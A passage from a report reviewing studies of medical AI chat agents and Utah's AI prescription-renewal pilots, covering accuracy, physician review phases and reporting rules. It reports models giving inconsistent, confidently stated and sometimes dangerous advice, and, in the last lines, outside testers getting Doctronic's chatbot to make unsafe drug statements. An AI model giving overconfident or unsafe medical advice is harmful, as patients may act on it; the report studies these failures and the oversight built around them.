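The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who had a language model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. People in all four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had.

The most striking result, the fall from about 95% to under 35%, concerns naming a condition. Choosing the right action matters more for safety, and the models alone did that only 56% of the time on average, so a participant who followed a model's best advice exactly would still often have made the wrong choice.

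#### What users left out and what they ignored

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message lacked information the model needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The participants had all read a complete description of the case, but they did not know which details mattered. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could cause the symptoms, which gave the model little reason to suggest anything else.

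Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, about half or more of the participants left it out of their final answer. Choosing was harder because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were little better than chance at picking the right ones.

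The advice also varied for no good reason. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. Another participant said they made their choice because "the AI seemed pretty confident", although a model's stated confidence can be high even when it makes a dangerous mistake.

Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. His explanation fits the results for naming conditions better than the results for choosing an action, where the models' knowledge was also weak.

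#### Simulated users did better

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. These simulated users chose the right action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten runs or in none.

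A model's success with simulated users only weakly predicted whether real people would choose the right action, and did not predict whether they would name a relevant condition. PatientAgentBench uses more varied simulated patients, some of them terse or confused, so its results may carry over better to real people. Confirming this would require real people to try the same agents on the same cases.

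The Oxford experiment was partly artificial too, because participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms they did not have. Someone frightened by their own headache might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more. The models also had no medical records to supply missing details.

### Newer models and agents that ask questions

All three models in the Oxford experiment are now well out of date. No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly with current models, but later studies have tested a likely remedy, making the AI ask for the missing information.

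The largest of them, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), studied 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who described their own symptoms to an AI agent. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is only slightly newer than the Oxford models. The researchers, most of them at Google, randomly assigned people to one of five versions. One version worked like an ordinary chatbot and let users decide what to mention. The other four interviewed users, either with the standard questions medical students learn (when did it start, where is it, what makes it worse) or with questions the model chose.

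Each version produced a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers checked the lists using 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and doctors examined 517 of these cases in detail. The interviewing versions included the right diagnosis among their top five 28% more often, on average, than the ordinary chatbot. Their accuracy was 78% with the standard questions and 72% with the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance.

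Doctors who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses were less accurate than SymptomAI. But they could not question the patients, and might have done better if they could. Participants also supplied the diagnoses used to judge accuracy, and some probably knew what they had before they opened the app.

SymptomAI's accuracy can be compared with the second row of the Oxford table, which shows how often the right condition came up in the conversation. The Oxford participants lost much of that benefit by choosing badly among the suggestions. Breda and colleagues measured the AI's list, not the user's choice from it, so their results do not show whether a better interview leads to better decisions.

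People seem willing to answer a health AI's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 Americans tried two AI systems on their own health questions. They preferred the one that asked for context to the one that rarely did, even though its conversations tended to be longer. This is encouraging for designs such as Amazon's redesigned test agent, which also asks questions before acting.

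### Whether patients can tell good advice from bad

When no clinician reads an AI's answer, the patient is the only person who can reject it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well lay readers do this. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. These answers were short, and GPT-3 is now a very old model.

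The researchers then chose 30 accurate AI answers, 30 less accurate ones and 30 answers by doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten of these without knowing whether each came from AI or a doctor.

| Answer | Readers who considered it valid | Trust, out of 5 | Willingness to follow it, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, less accurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
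| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. They rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher, so they may have noticed some of the difference, but most would still have accepted the less accurate ones. The differences in their willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance.

The "less accurate" group covered a wide range of answers, so the result is less alarming than it looks. An answer fell into this group even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". Readers also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and may have rated them lower for that reason. In a separate experiment, labeling AI answers as written by a doctor increased readers' trust in the accurate ones but had no clear effect on the less accurate ones, which again suggests that people can judge quality to some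 extent.

Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but they also write more fluently, so lay readers may find the remaining mistakes just as hard to spot.

A more recent experiment, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared how patients and clinicians judged the same conversations. The participants were 802 adults who said they wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. Google's health app randomly gave each of them either a specially designed agent or a plain chatbot, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent asked about the visit, explained what to expect and drew up questions for the doctor.

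Among users who answered a survey, 74% of those with the agent felt prepared, compared with 57% of those with the plain chatbot. Clinicians who knew nothing about the study's design rated 67% of the agent's conversations as comprehensive at every step, compared with 51% of the chatbot's. They rated at least one step as less than clearly safe in 6% of the agent's conversations and 4% of the chatbot's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

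Patients' ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings. Tan and colleagues tested only for a moderate or stronger correlation, so a weak one may exist. Even so, a company that relies on satisfaction scores or a thumbs-down button to find bad answers will probably miss many of them.

The study has little data on what happened at the appointments. Two weeks later, only 59 of the people who answered a follow-up survey had seen a clinician. About 70% of each group had raised the topics they had prepared.

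### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Google's parent company funded the study, which had no control group.

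All the patients had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint, and the clinic's triage staff had already decided they did not need emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose primary language was not English and anyone who could not use a laptop or desktop computer. They offered patients $25 to take part and later raised this to $50 because recruitment was slow. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. In all, 114 patients started a chat with AMIE and 100 completed it.

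Two of the others had to stop because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason in their chart, one a concern involving pregnancy and the other mental health. Such patients use consumer products all the time, without clinic staff to screen them first.

#### What AMIE did and who watched

AMIE asked the patient about their complaint and medical history up to five days before the appointment. It summarised the answers so that the patient could correct any mistakes, then presented possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. If the patient asked, it also suggested next steps. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. AMIE had no access to the patient's health record, so it could take a recent potassium result into account only if the patient mentioned it.

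A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen. The physician had instructions to stop the chat if they saw a risk of clinical harm, if the patient might hurt themselves or someone else, if the AI caused serious distress, or if the patient wanted to end it. Afterwards, the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

The physicians never stopped a chat, but they commented in three cases. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still in the future.

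None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The three remarks are more informative, because two concerned emergencies and an unsupervised product would have nobody to add them. Brodeur and colleagues could not test how well AMIE recognises a real emergency, because no patient in the study needed emergency care.

The clinician at the appointment was a second check, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. Research staff sent these documents by email, so clinicians might read them more often if the system were built into the clinic's own software. When clinicians had read the material, they found it helpful in 75% of cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

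#### Diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians used the patient's chart to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%). In 52 of the cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the standard for those cases was another clinician's judgement.

Without knowing which were which, physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

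The clinicians had the advantage of a medical record and usually a physical examination. Many had also read AMIE's suggestions, so the comparison cannot show how well they would have done without them. Neither the patients nor their clinicians saw AMIE's plans, so nobody acted on them. A plan can look safe to a reviewer and still fail when a patient cannot afford the test or misunderstands the dose.

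AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong, and higher confidence was not associated with greater accuracy. Low confidence would therefore be a poor trigger for escalation.

### Mo, a chatbot with a doctor behind it

The French health insurer Alan has let its members chat with doctors through an app since 2020. In 2024 it added Mo, an AI system that combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week randomised experiment from that autumn. Most of the researchers worked for Alan.

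Members started 1,566 conversations while Mo was active. Mo ruled out 640 of them because they concerned insurance or administration, or showed signs of mental distress. The researchers randomly selected about half of the remaining 926, and the app offered those patients a chat with Mo before a doctor joined. Some declined or did not answer, while 340 started a chat with Mo and 298 completed it. The control group talked only with doctors.

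#### Fifteen minutes

A doctor had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes. The doctor could stop Mo at any time or hide a message, but then had to take over. After Mo finished, the doctor read the whole conversation and contacted the patient to confirm the advice or add to it.

This was retrospective review, because patients saw each message before a doctor had approved it, but it was much faster than usual. Mo typically answered within seconds and the patient replied in about a minute. Mo sent roughly four messages per conversation, so a patient could finish the chat in about five minutes, before the deadline for rating even the first message. The check-in afterwards was therefore an important protection, because it reached every patient who completed a chat and the doctor could still correct the advice before most patients had acted on it.

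Doctors rated 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages positively. They rated 45 as poor and hid three. They considered 95% of the 298 completed conversations good or excellent and none dangerous overall, but found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one. The true rate of such conversations could plausibly be from about 0.01% to 1.9%. Alan had more than 58,000 chats in nine months, so if Mo had handled them all, between about six and more than 1,000 could have contained such inaccuracies.

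The doctors did not rate their colleagues' conversations in the same way, so the experiment cannot show whether Mo was more or less safe than a doctor. The randomised comparison covers only patients' opinions. Patients in the Mo group rated satisfaction (4.58 compared with 4.42 out of 5) and clarity slightly higher, and trust and empathy about the same. Only 20% of patients gave a rating. Since a doctor joined each conversation, these scores also describe Mo and a doctor together.

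The patients were younger than the people most likely to need a prescription renewal. Their average age was 32, and three quarters were 36 or younger. The researchers excluded conversations with attached documents or pictures, so they did not test how Mo would explain an uploaded lab report.

### From these studies to unsupervised products

The patients who used AMIE had an appointment within five days, and 98 of the 100 kept it. If AMIE had wrongly reassured someone, a clinician would probably have found out that week. Someone who asks a consumer product at home may decide not to book an appointment because of its answer. Monitoring every chat doesn't measure this risk, because it arises after the chat ends.

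AMIE's patients knew that a physician was watching, so they may also have typed more carefully or argued less. Combined with the screening, this probably makes the results look better than they would in ordinary use. But today's products can run on much stronger models and read medical records that AMIE lacked.

The AMIE and Mo studies are also too small to show that serious harm is rare. Together they had about 400 conversations. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, researchers would need about 30,000 conversations without a single case.

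SymptomAI comes closer to that number, and its users talked to the agent at home with no clinician watching. But when the researchers later asked participants for a diagnosis, fewer than one in ten gave one. Someone who stayed at home when they should have gone to hospital could easily be among those who didn't answer. A study of this size would be much more useful if participants also agreed to let researchers check their hospital records.

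#### Prescriptions

None of the experiments above, including those with AMIE and Mo, let an AI start, renew or adjust a drug. Alan's chat service did not offer prescriptions. These studies are therefore better evidence about an agent's questions and advice than about its medication decisions. Utah's pilots, by contrast, involve real renewals.

Researchers can estimate how an agent would handle renewals on its own while a physician still makes every decision. The agent records its decision first, and then a physician who has not seen it decides using the full record and any blood test that is due. Each renewal that the agent approved but the physician stopped counts as a possible error that never reached the patient.

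A study has to be large to detect rare dangers. A smaller trial could count more common events, such as the agent renewing a drug when a required blood test is overdue. It could also record how many patients run out of tablets while they wait for a decision, because otherwise an agent that refuses every doubtful request would look perfectly safe.

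## The Utah prescription pilots: rules and safeguards

Utah's pilots partly follow this design, in which software and a physician both judge each renewal. In the first phase, the software makes a recommendation and a physician decides before anything is sent to the pharmacy. But the physician already knows the recommendation and, in the first pilot, relies largely on information the software has collected. If the results satisfy the state, physicians can review prescriptions after they are sent, and later review only a sample.

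The rules for each pilot are in a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract under which Utah temporarily does not enforce named rules against a company testing AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates these contracts, but the agency that regulates the activity also has to sign. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

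Doctronic and the two state agencies signed the first prescription agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The published text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is titled a draft but has all three signatures. The agreement runs for 12 months, and either the office or Doctronic can end it earlier for any reason.

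In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, state senator Kirk Cullimore said the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". The agreement itself goes further. It allows Doctronic's AI to "authorize the renewal" of a Utah resident's verified prescription. As long as Doctronic keeps to the agreed limits, the division relaxes several duties:

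- It will not act against Doctronic for practising without a licence when the software authorises a renewal.
- It will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber of these renewals, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient.
- It treats Doctronic as having met the telehealth duty to document a patient's history and symptoms if the software follows the agreed workflow.
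- It does not require Doctronic to create and keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them, as telehealth providers normally must.

Doctronic still has to log every decision, and privacy law still applies. But there is no record to pass on, so a patient's family doctor may see in pharmacy data that the patient received more tablets and never learn what the patient told the software about side effects.

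Before the software discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. The required disclosures do not include a warning that the software may not see recent blood tests.

### A renewal step by step

The agreement incorporates Doctronic's own proposal, which describes the following workflow:

1. The patient creates a free account, and an identity company such as CLEAR or ID.me verifies who they are to a federal standard. This should stop people from collecting the same drug through several accounts.
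2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with the verified identity.
3. Doctronic checks Surescripts for the most recent prescription. If there is a newer one with a different dose or schedule, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.
4. The software asks how the patient takes the drug, what it is for, whether it works and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, symptoms, recent changes in health and whether the patient has had the appropriate blood tests, and checks their other drugs and supplements for interactions.
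5. The software applies clinical guidelines. If a renewal fits them, it prepares a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. In the first phase a physician reviews this before it goes to the pharmacy. If the case falls outside the guidelines, a physician decides what to do.
6. The pharmacist sees that the prescription came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that patients must verify they are in Utah and that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal.

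If the software cannot read the label or match the name at the second step, it stops and gives the patient an email address for technical support rather than referring them to a physician. This is a reasonable precaution against fraud, but a patient with a smudged label may be about to run out of a drug they still need.

Lisinopril is on Doctronic's formulary, so the woman with a potassium of 5.8 could use the service. She would probably pass the checks of her identity, label and pharmacy record, so the outcome would depend on the interview. If she mentioned the stomach bug and her visit to urgent care, the software might escalate the case. But if it asked only whether she had had her blood tests, she could truthfully say she had one last week, even if she didn't know the result.

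#### When the software must hand over

Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point. The software must also escalate when a case is too complex, information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but does not specify them, so outsiders cannot tell which side effects or illnesses would stop a renewal.

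Doctronic also promises automatic monitoring, in which a language model evaluates every conversation and other software looks for medication errors, dangerous interactions and signs that a patient is getting worse. Like Amazon's auditor agents, these checks may catch mistakes in how the software handled a patient's information, but they do not add any new information about the patient.

### From checking everyone to checking a sample

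Under the signed agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance once a year.

Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. This differed from the signed text but is close to the rule the state later adopted. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

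This change makes the first phase much stricter. The original formulary had 192 entries, so if 250 patients had each renewed one drug, physicians would have reviewed an average of 1.3 cases per entry. The formulary's drugs fall into nine classes. If the office means these classes by "groups", physicians will have to check at least 2,250 renewals before every group can leave the first phase.

Drugs in the same class can carry very different risks. The cardiovascular class includes statins, which lower cholesterol, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium. A series of statin renewals without problems could therefore help move spironolactone to retrospective review.

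Reviewing even 250 renewals of a single drug would reveal only fairly common problems. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be about 1.2%.

The signed agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase. Physicians also score disagreements for risk. In April, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing promised in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before advancing. Without a minimum rate, the state can hold the pilot back over a few serious errors, but it can also advance the pilot on a record that others would consider too weak.

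In the second phase, the speed of review matters as much as its quality. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing wrote that physicians would review prescriptions "soon after" the software issued them, but the agreement sets no deadline. It also does not describe how Doctronic would recall a bad prescription from the pharmacy or reach a patient who already has the tablets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says only that Doctronic's doctors will follow up with patients as needed.

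### What the software may renew

Doctronic's software is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician in person or by video. The agreement doesn't specify that number, which depends on the accepted standard of care for each drug.

The formulary runs from vitamin E and allergy tablets to drugs for diabetes, depression and heart failure. Several Utah doctors and pharmacists reviewed it before the launch, and the state removed the drugs they considered too risky.

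The remaining list leaves out warfarin and lithium, for which doctors adjust the dose according to frequent blood tests. But it includes lisinopril, spironolactone, metformin and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, and doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients who take any of these. In May, the office described the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is true only if that means frequent tests used to adjust the dose.

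### What Doctronic has to report

Each month, Doctronic must tell the office how many requests its software accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must report the agreement rates for acceptances and denials separately, which is useful because a disagreement about an acceptance may mean a dangerous renewal, whereas a disagreement about a denial usually means an unnecessary delay. The monthly report also includes complaints, observations from Doctronic's physicians and excerpts from a random sample of cases.

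Doctronic must also report any harm to a patient that it learns a renewal has caused. But the reporting rules do not require it to contact patients later or check hospital records. If the woman developed an abnormal heart rhythm and an ambulance took her to hospital, Doctronic might never find out.

By spring, the office and Doctronic had agreed to focus on the main safety figures first. They planned to add data on costs, public health and different patient groups later.

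### The dispute over health records

Critics of the pilot objected that the software did not have full access to patients' electronic health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this objection in May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

It accepted that an electronic health record supports a better decision. Besides blood tests and recent notes, the record may show that a patient whose drug can harm a fetus is newly pregnant, or that someone who takes an antidepressant has been newly diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

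However, the office pointed out that clinicians often make decisions without a full record. By 2021, about 96% of US general hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified EHR systems, but many of these systems exchanged data poorly. For years, telehealth companies have renewed prescriptions for long-term drugs without seeing records from the patient's other doctors.

The office also compared the pilot with emergency departments and with pharmacists' emergency refills, which most states allow. Those comparisons are weaker, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and an emergency refill is a stopgap, while Doctronic offers renewals as a regular service.

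#### Three options

The office considered three rules:

- **Option A, a requirement.** Doctronic could renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's EHR from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free video or phone appointment with a Doctronic clinician. That appointment would start a new record.
- **Option B, encouragement.** Doctronic would recommend sharing the EHR or booking the free appointment by the patient's second visit at the latest. Patients could decline and still use the service, and Doctronic would record why they declined.
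- **Option C, no change.** The pilot would continue under its existing terms.

The office recommended Option B. It worried that a requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who by one 2023 estimate made up 22.1% of Utah adults. It also expected that the reasons patients gave for declining would show what prevents them from sharing their records.

But Option A would have excluded only the people in that 22.1% who could not or would not attend the free appointment, which was open to people without a record. The appointment would have solved the information problem only if the clinician ordered any blood test that was due.

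The office also argued that a requirement would add little safety because the formulary already left out the most sensitive drugs and physicians reviewed every renewal in the first phase. The argument about the formulary is doubtful for drugs such as lisinopril and spironolactone. Physicians stop reviewing every renewal once a drug moves to the next phase, so that argument supports postponing a requirement more than rejecting one.

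Finally, it argued that the pilot would produce evidence about AI prescription renewals that nobody yet had. Option B could help provide this evidence if Doctronic compared patients who shared their electronic health records with those who did not. The comparison would be imperfect because patients who decline to share may differ in other ways. Doctronic would also need to follow both groups to find harm missing from its own records.

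### Which drug conditions the state adopted

In the same memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed stricter rules for drugs that had worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, and it consulted clinical experts on the details. The table compares these proposals with the contract changes listed in the office's FAQ, which the office updated after approving the newer pilots.

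| Drug | Proposed condition | Listed as a contract change? |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it, along with similar drugs | Yes, for flecainide |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Screening questions before every renewal; current lab values on file; an initial 30-day supply; a physician visit around day 90 and a review twice a year after that | No |
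| Steroids such as prednisone | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter | No |
| Chlorthalidone | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal; a physician visit at day 90 | No |

An agent can apply some rules without an EHR, such as the screening questions for the clot-preventing drugs. The software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, symptoms of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned operations. It would refer the patient to a physician if any answer was "yes". The proposed visits and blood tests would check for problems patients may not notice, such as worsening kidney function.

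The state also removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets that can cause dependence. Its list of changes does not mention Option B. Doctronic may have built some of the other safeguards into its software without changing the contract, since the office had asked it to document that they were in place. But the public documents confirm only the removal of the two drugs and the new way of counting the first 250 prescriptions.

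The proposals would leave gaps even if Doctronic adopted all of them. The office did not name ticagrelor among the drugs that need questions about bleeding, although it prevents clots in a similar way to clopidogrel. The blood test for chlorthalidone would not apply to the other diuretics on the formulary, including spironolactone and furosemide, although these also affect potassium. It would not apply to lisinopril either.

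### Rules cannot escalate on facts the system does not see

The state presents automatic escalation as one of the pilot's main protections. Critics can reply that no rule will be triggered by a fact missing from the system's data, such as the woman's potassium result.

The pilot's early results partly support this reply. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in 9% of the renewals the software recommended, the reviewing physician wanted more information, such as lab results. The escalation rules had not stopped these renewals. Under retrospective review, the prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy before a physician asked for that information.

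TechTarget reports that Doctronic's software already escalated some requests because the patient needed new lab work. The proposed rule for chlorthalidone would make such escalation compulsory.

However, such a rule would stop many patients who could safely take the drug but cannot produce a recent result. If most requests for lisinopril went to a physician for this reason, the software would save little time on that drug. One compromise would be to let patients upload a lab report, or to give them a short renewal while they arrange a test. A short renewal would be risky for the woman with high potassium, so the software would still have to ask about recent illness and visits to other clinics.

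The dispute is therefore partly about who should bear the consequences of missing information. Option B preserves access for patients who would otherwise lose the service, but leaves some of them exposed to dangers that are unknown to them and missing from the software's data. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the medical board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

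### Legion Health

Utah signed a second agreement on prescription renewals, with Legion Health, in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The agreement covers only psychiatric drugs that patients take long term, such as common antidepressants, and excludes controlled substances and antipsychotics.

Patients must be stable and under a psychiatrist's care. They must not have had a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The software must hand over to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

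These rules suit software that gets its information by talking to patients. Whether an antidepressant still works depends largely on how the patient feels, and a conversation can reveal this better than it can reveal a potassium level. But patients may hide suicidal thoughts or fail to recognise their own mania, so the conversation cannot fully replace a psychiatrist who knows them.

Legion also has clearer targets than Doctronic. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and must agree with the software on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree on more than 99%. After that, only monthly random samples are required.

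The first target allows at most four disagreements and the second at most nine. A disagreement over a harmless detail counts the same as one over a renewal for someone in danger, so the state would still need to look at each case.

### August AI

In October, Utah announced another prescription-renewal pilot, with August AI. The company said its first formulary would have about 148 drugs and that it would begin with the lower-risk ones, FOX 13 reported. As in the Doctronic pilot, the software may not start a drug or change a dose.

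Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreements, describes how the software verifies the patient's identity, compares the request with Surescripts data, and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. Physicians or other licensed prescribers review renewals in advance at first, and only afterwards in later phases.

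The state has tried to apply what it learned from Doctronic. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, Zach Boyd, who directs the AI policy office, said the August AI pilot has better EHR integration, outside evaluation and a formula for rating the risk of each type of prescription. The company is also more clearly responsible for what its system does.

EHR integration could fix the main weakness of the Doctronic pilot, but only if patients use it and the software acts on the information in the records. It is unclear from Boyd's description whether August AI must have a patient's EHR or only tries to get it.

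### Nolla Health

Nolla Health's pilot is the first in which AI can prescribe a drug the patient has not taken before. It treats only mild to moderate acne, using only topical treatments such as creams and gels. HealthDay (2026) reports that the pilot's formulary has eight drugs and that the company began offering prescriptions on 5 October.

The patient photographs their face from five angles and answers questions about their medical history. The software scores the acne and uses the score and the patient's answers to choose a treatment. It must stop or escalate if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne or has a condition that makes the drug unsafe. It may not prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause birth defects.

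Two physicians independently review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions directly and physicians review them weekly. After that, they check at least 10% each month.

To advance, Nolla's software must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops", the conditions that should rule a patient out. The second requirement is a weaker test when fewer patients have a hard stop. If ten of the first 100 patients have one, software that typically misses one in five would still have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of catching all ten.

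Nolla's initial prescriptions may be easier to check than a lisinopril renewal, although an initial prescription sounds riskier. The software and the physicians can both see the patient's skin in the photographs, and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. In a lisinopril renewal, the most important fact may be in a record that neither the software nor the physicians can see. The main exceptions for Nolla are pregnancy and other illnesses, for which its software has to rely on what patients report.

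Using two physicians could also show how much doctors disagree with each other, which would help distinguish the software's mistakes from ordinary differences of opinion. If the doctors agree on only 90% of treatments, requiring 95% agreement from the software would be hard to interpret.

The table compares the review rules in the four pilots.

| Pilot | What the software may prescribe | Prior review | Review after the prescription goes out | Target for advancing |
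|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 drugs | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients in the signed text, then 5–10% of renewals a month | State approval; no minimum agreement rate in the signed text |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
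| August AI | Renewals of about 148 drugs | First phase | Later phases | Performance benchmarks and state approval |
| Nolla Health | Initial prescriptions and renewals of eight acne drugs | First 100 patients, by two physicians | Next 400 patients weekly, then at least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

### Outside evaluators and the medical board

Independent clinicians reviewed Doctronic's plan before the pilot started, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the start. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI policy office and comments on new proposals. Nolla met with the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician the board chose oversees the prescription reviews.

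This gives practising doctors a chance to object before patients use a system, but their role is advisory, and the two state agencies decide whether to sign. Bill Hamilton, a physician on the board, told FOX 13 that the working group's involvement is not blanket approval of the pilots.

Utah has also created a network of outside evaluators, including Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center, the Coalition for Health AI and Vega Health. Vega's chief executive, Mark Sendak, said the evaluators would assess a product's expected benefits and the ways it could fail. They will also specify what evidence could change the decision to accept or reject it. New proposals must go through this assessment, but the state can overrule the evaluators.

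Nolla and other pilots that start treatment also face stricter rules on incidents than Doctronic does. Companies must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and the system must then return to prior review of every case. The Doctronic agreement requires reports of harm, but without that deadline or an automatic return to prior review.

Outside auditors will also examine decision logs with patients' names removed and try to make the software break its rules. These checks can reveal errors that a company has overlooked or has little incentive to look for. But the logs contain only the information the software had. To find errors like the woman's renewal, auditors would need to compare a sample of renewals with lab results and hospital records from other providers.

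Utah may get a better opportunity to do this through Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, the state's largest health systems. Both signed framework agreements in October that let their departments propose AI pilots. A prescription renewal pilot at either system could use that system's EHR from the start, and researchers could check whether patients later came to its hospitals with complications.

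## The Utah prescription pilots: what the records show

Almost all the public results come from reports that Doctronic sent to the state. Utah published a summary of the first five months, and journalists later obtained figures up to September. The other three companies appear to have published no results. Nobody appears to have compared the pilots' renewals with later hospital records.

### The first five months

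About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports from Doctronic. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where its software and a physician disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits so far. People liked being able to use the service in several languages and at any hour, and some pharmacists found it convenient when a patient needed a new authorisation.

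Outside security testers got Doctronic's chatbot to make unsafe statements about drugs. The office responded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

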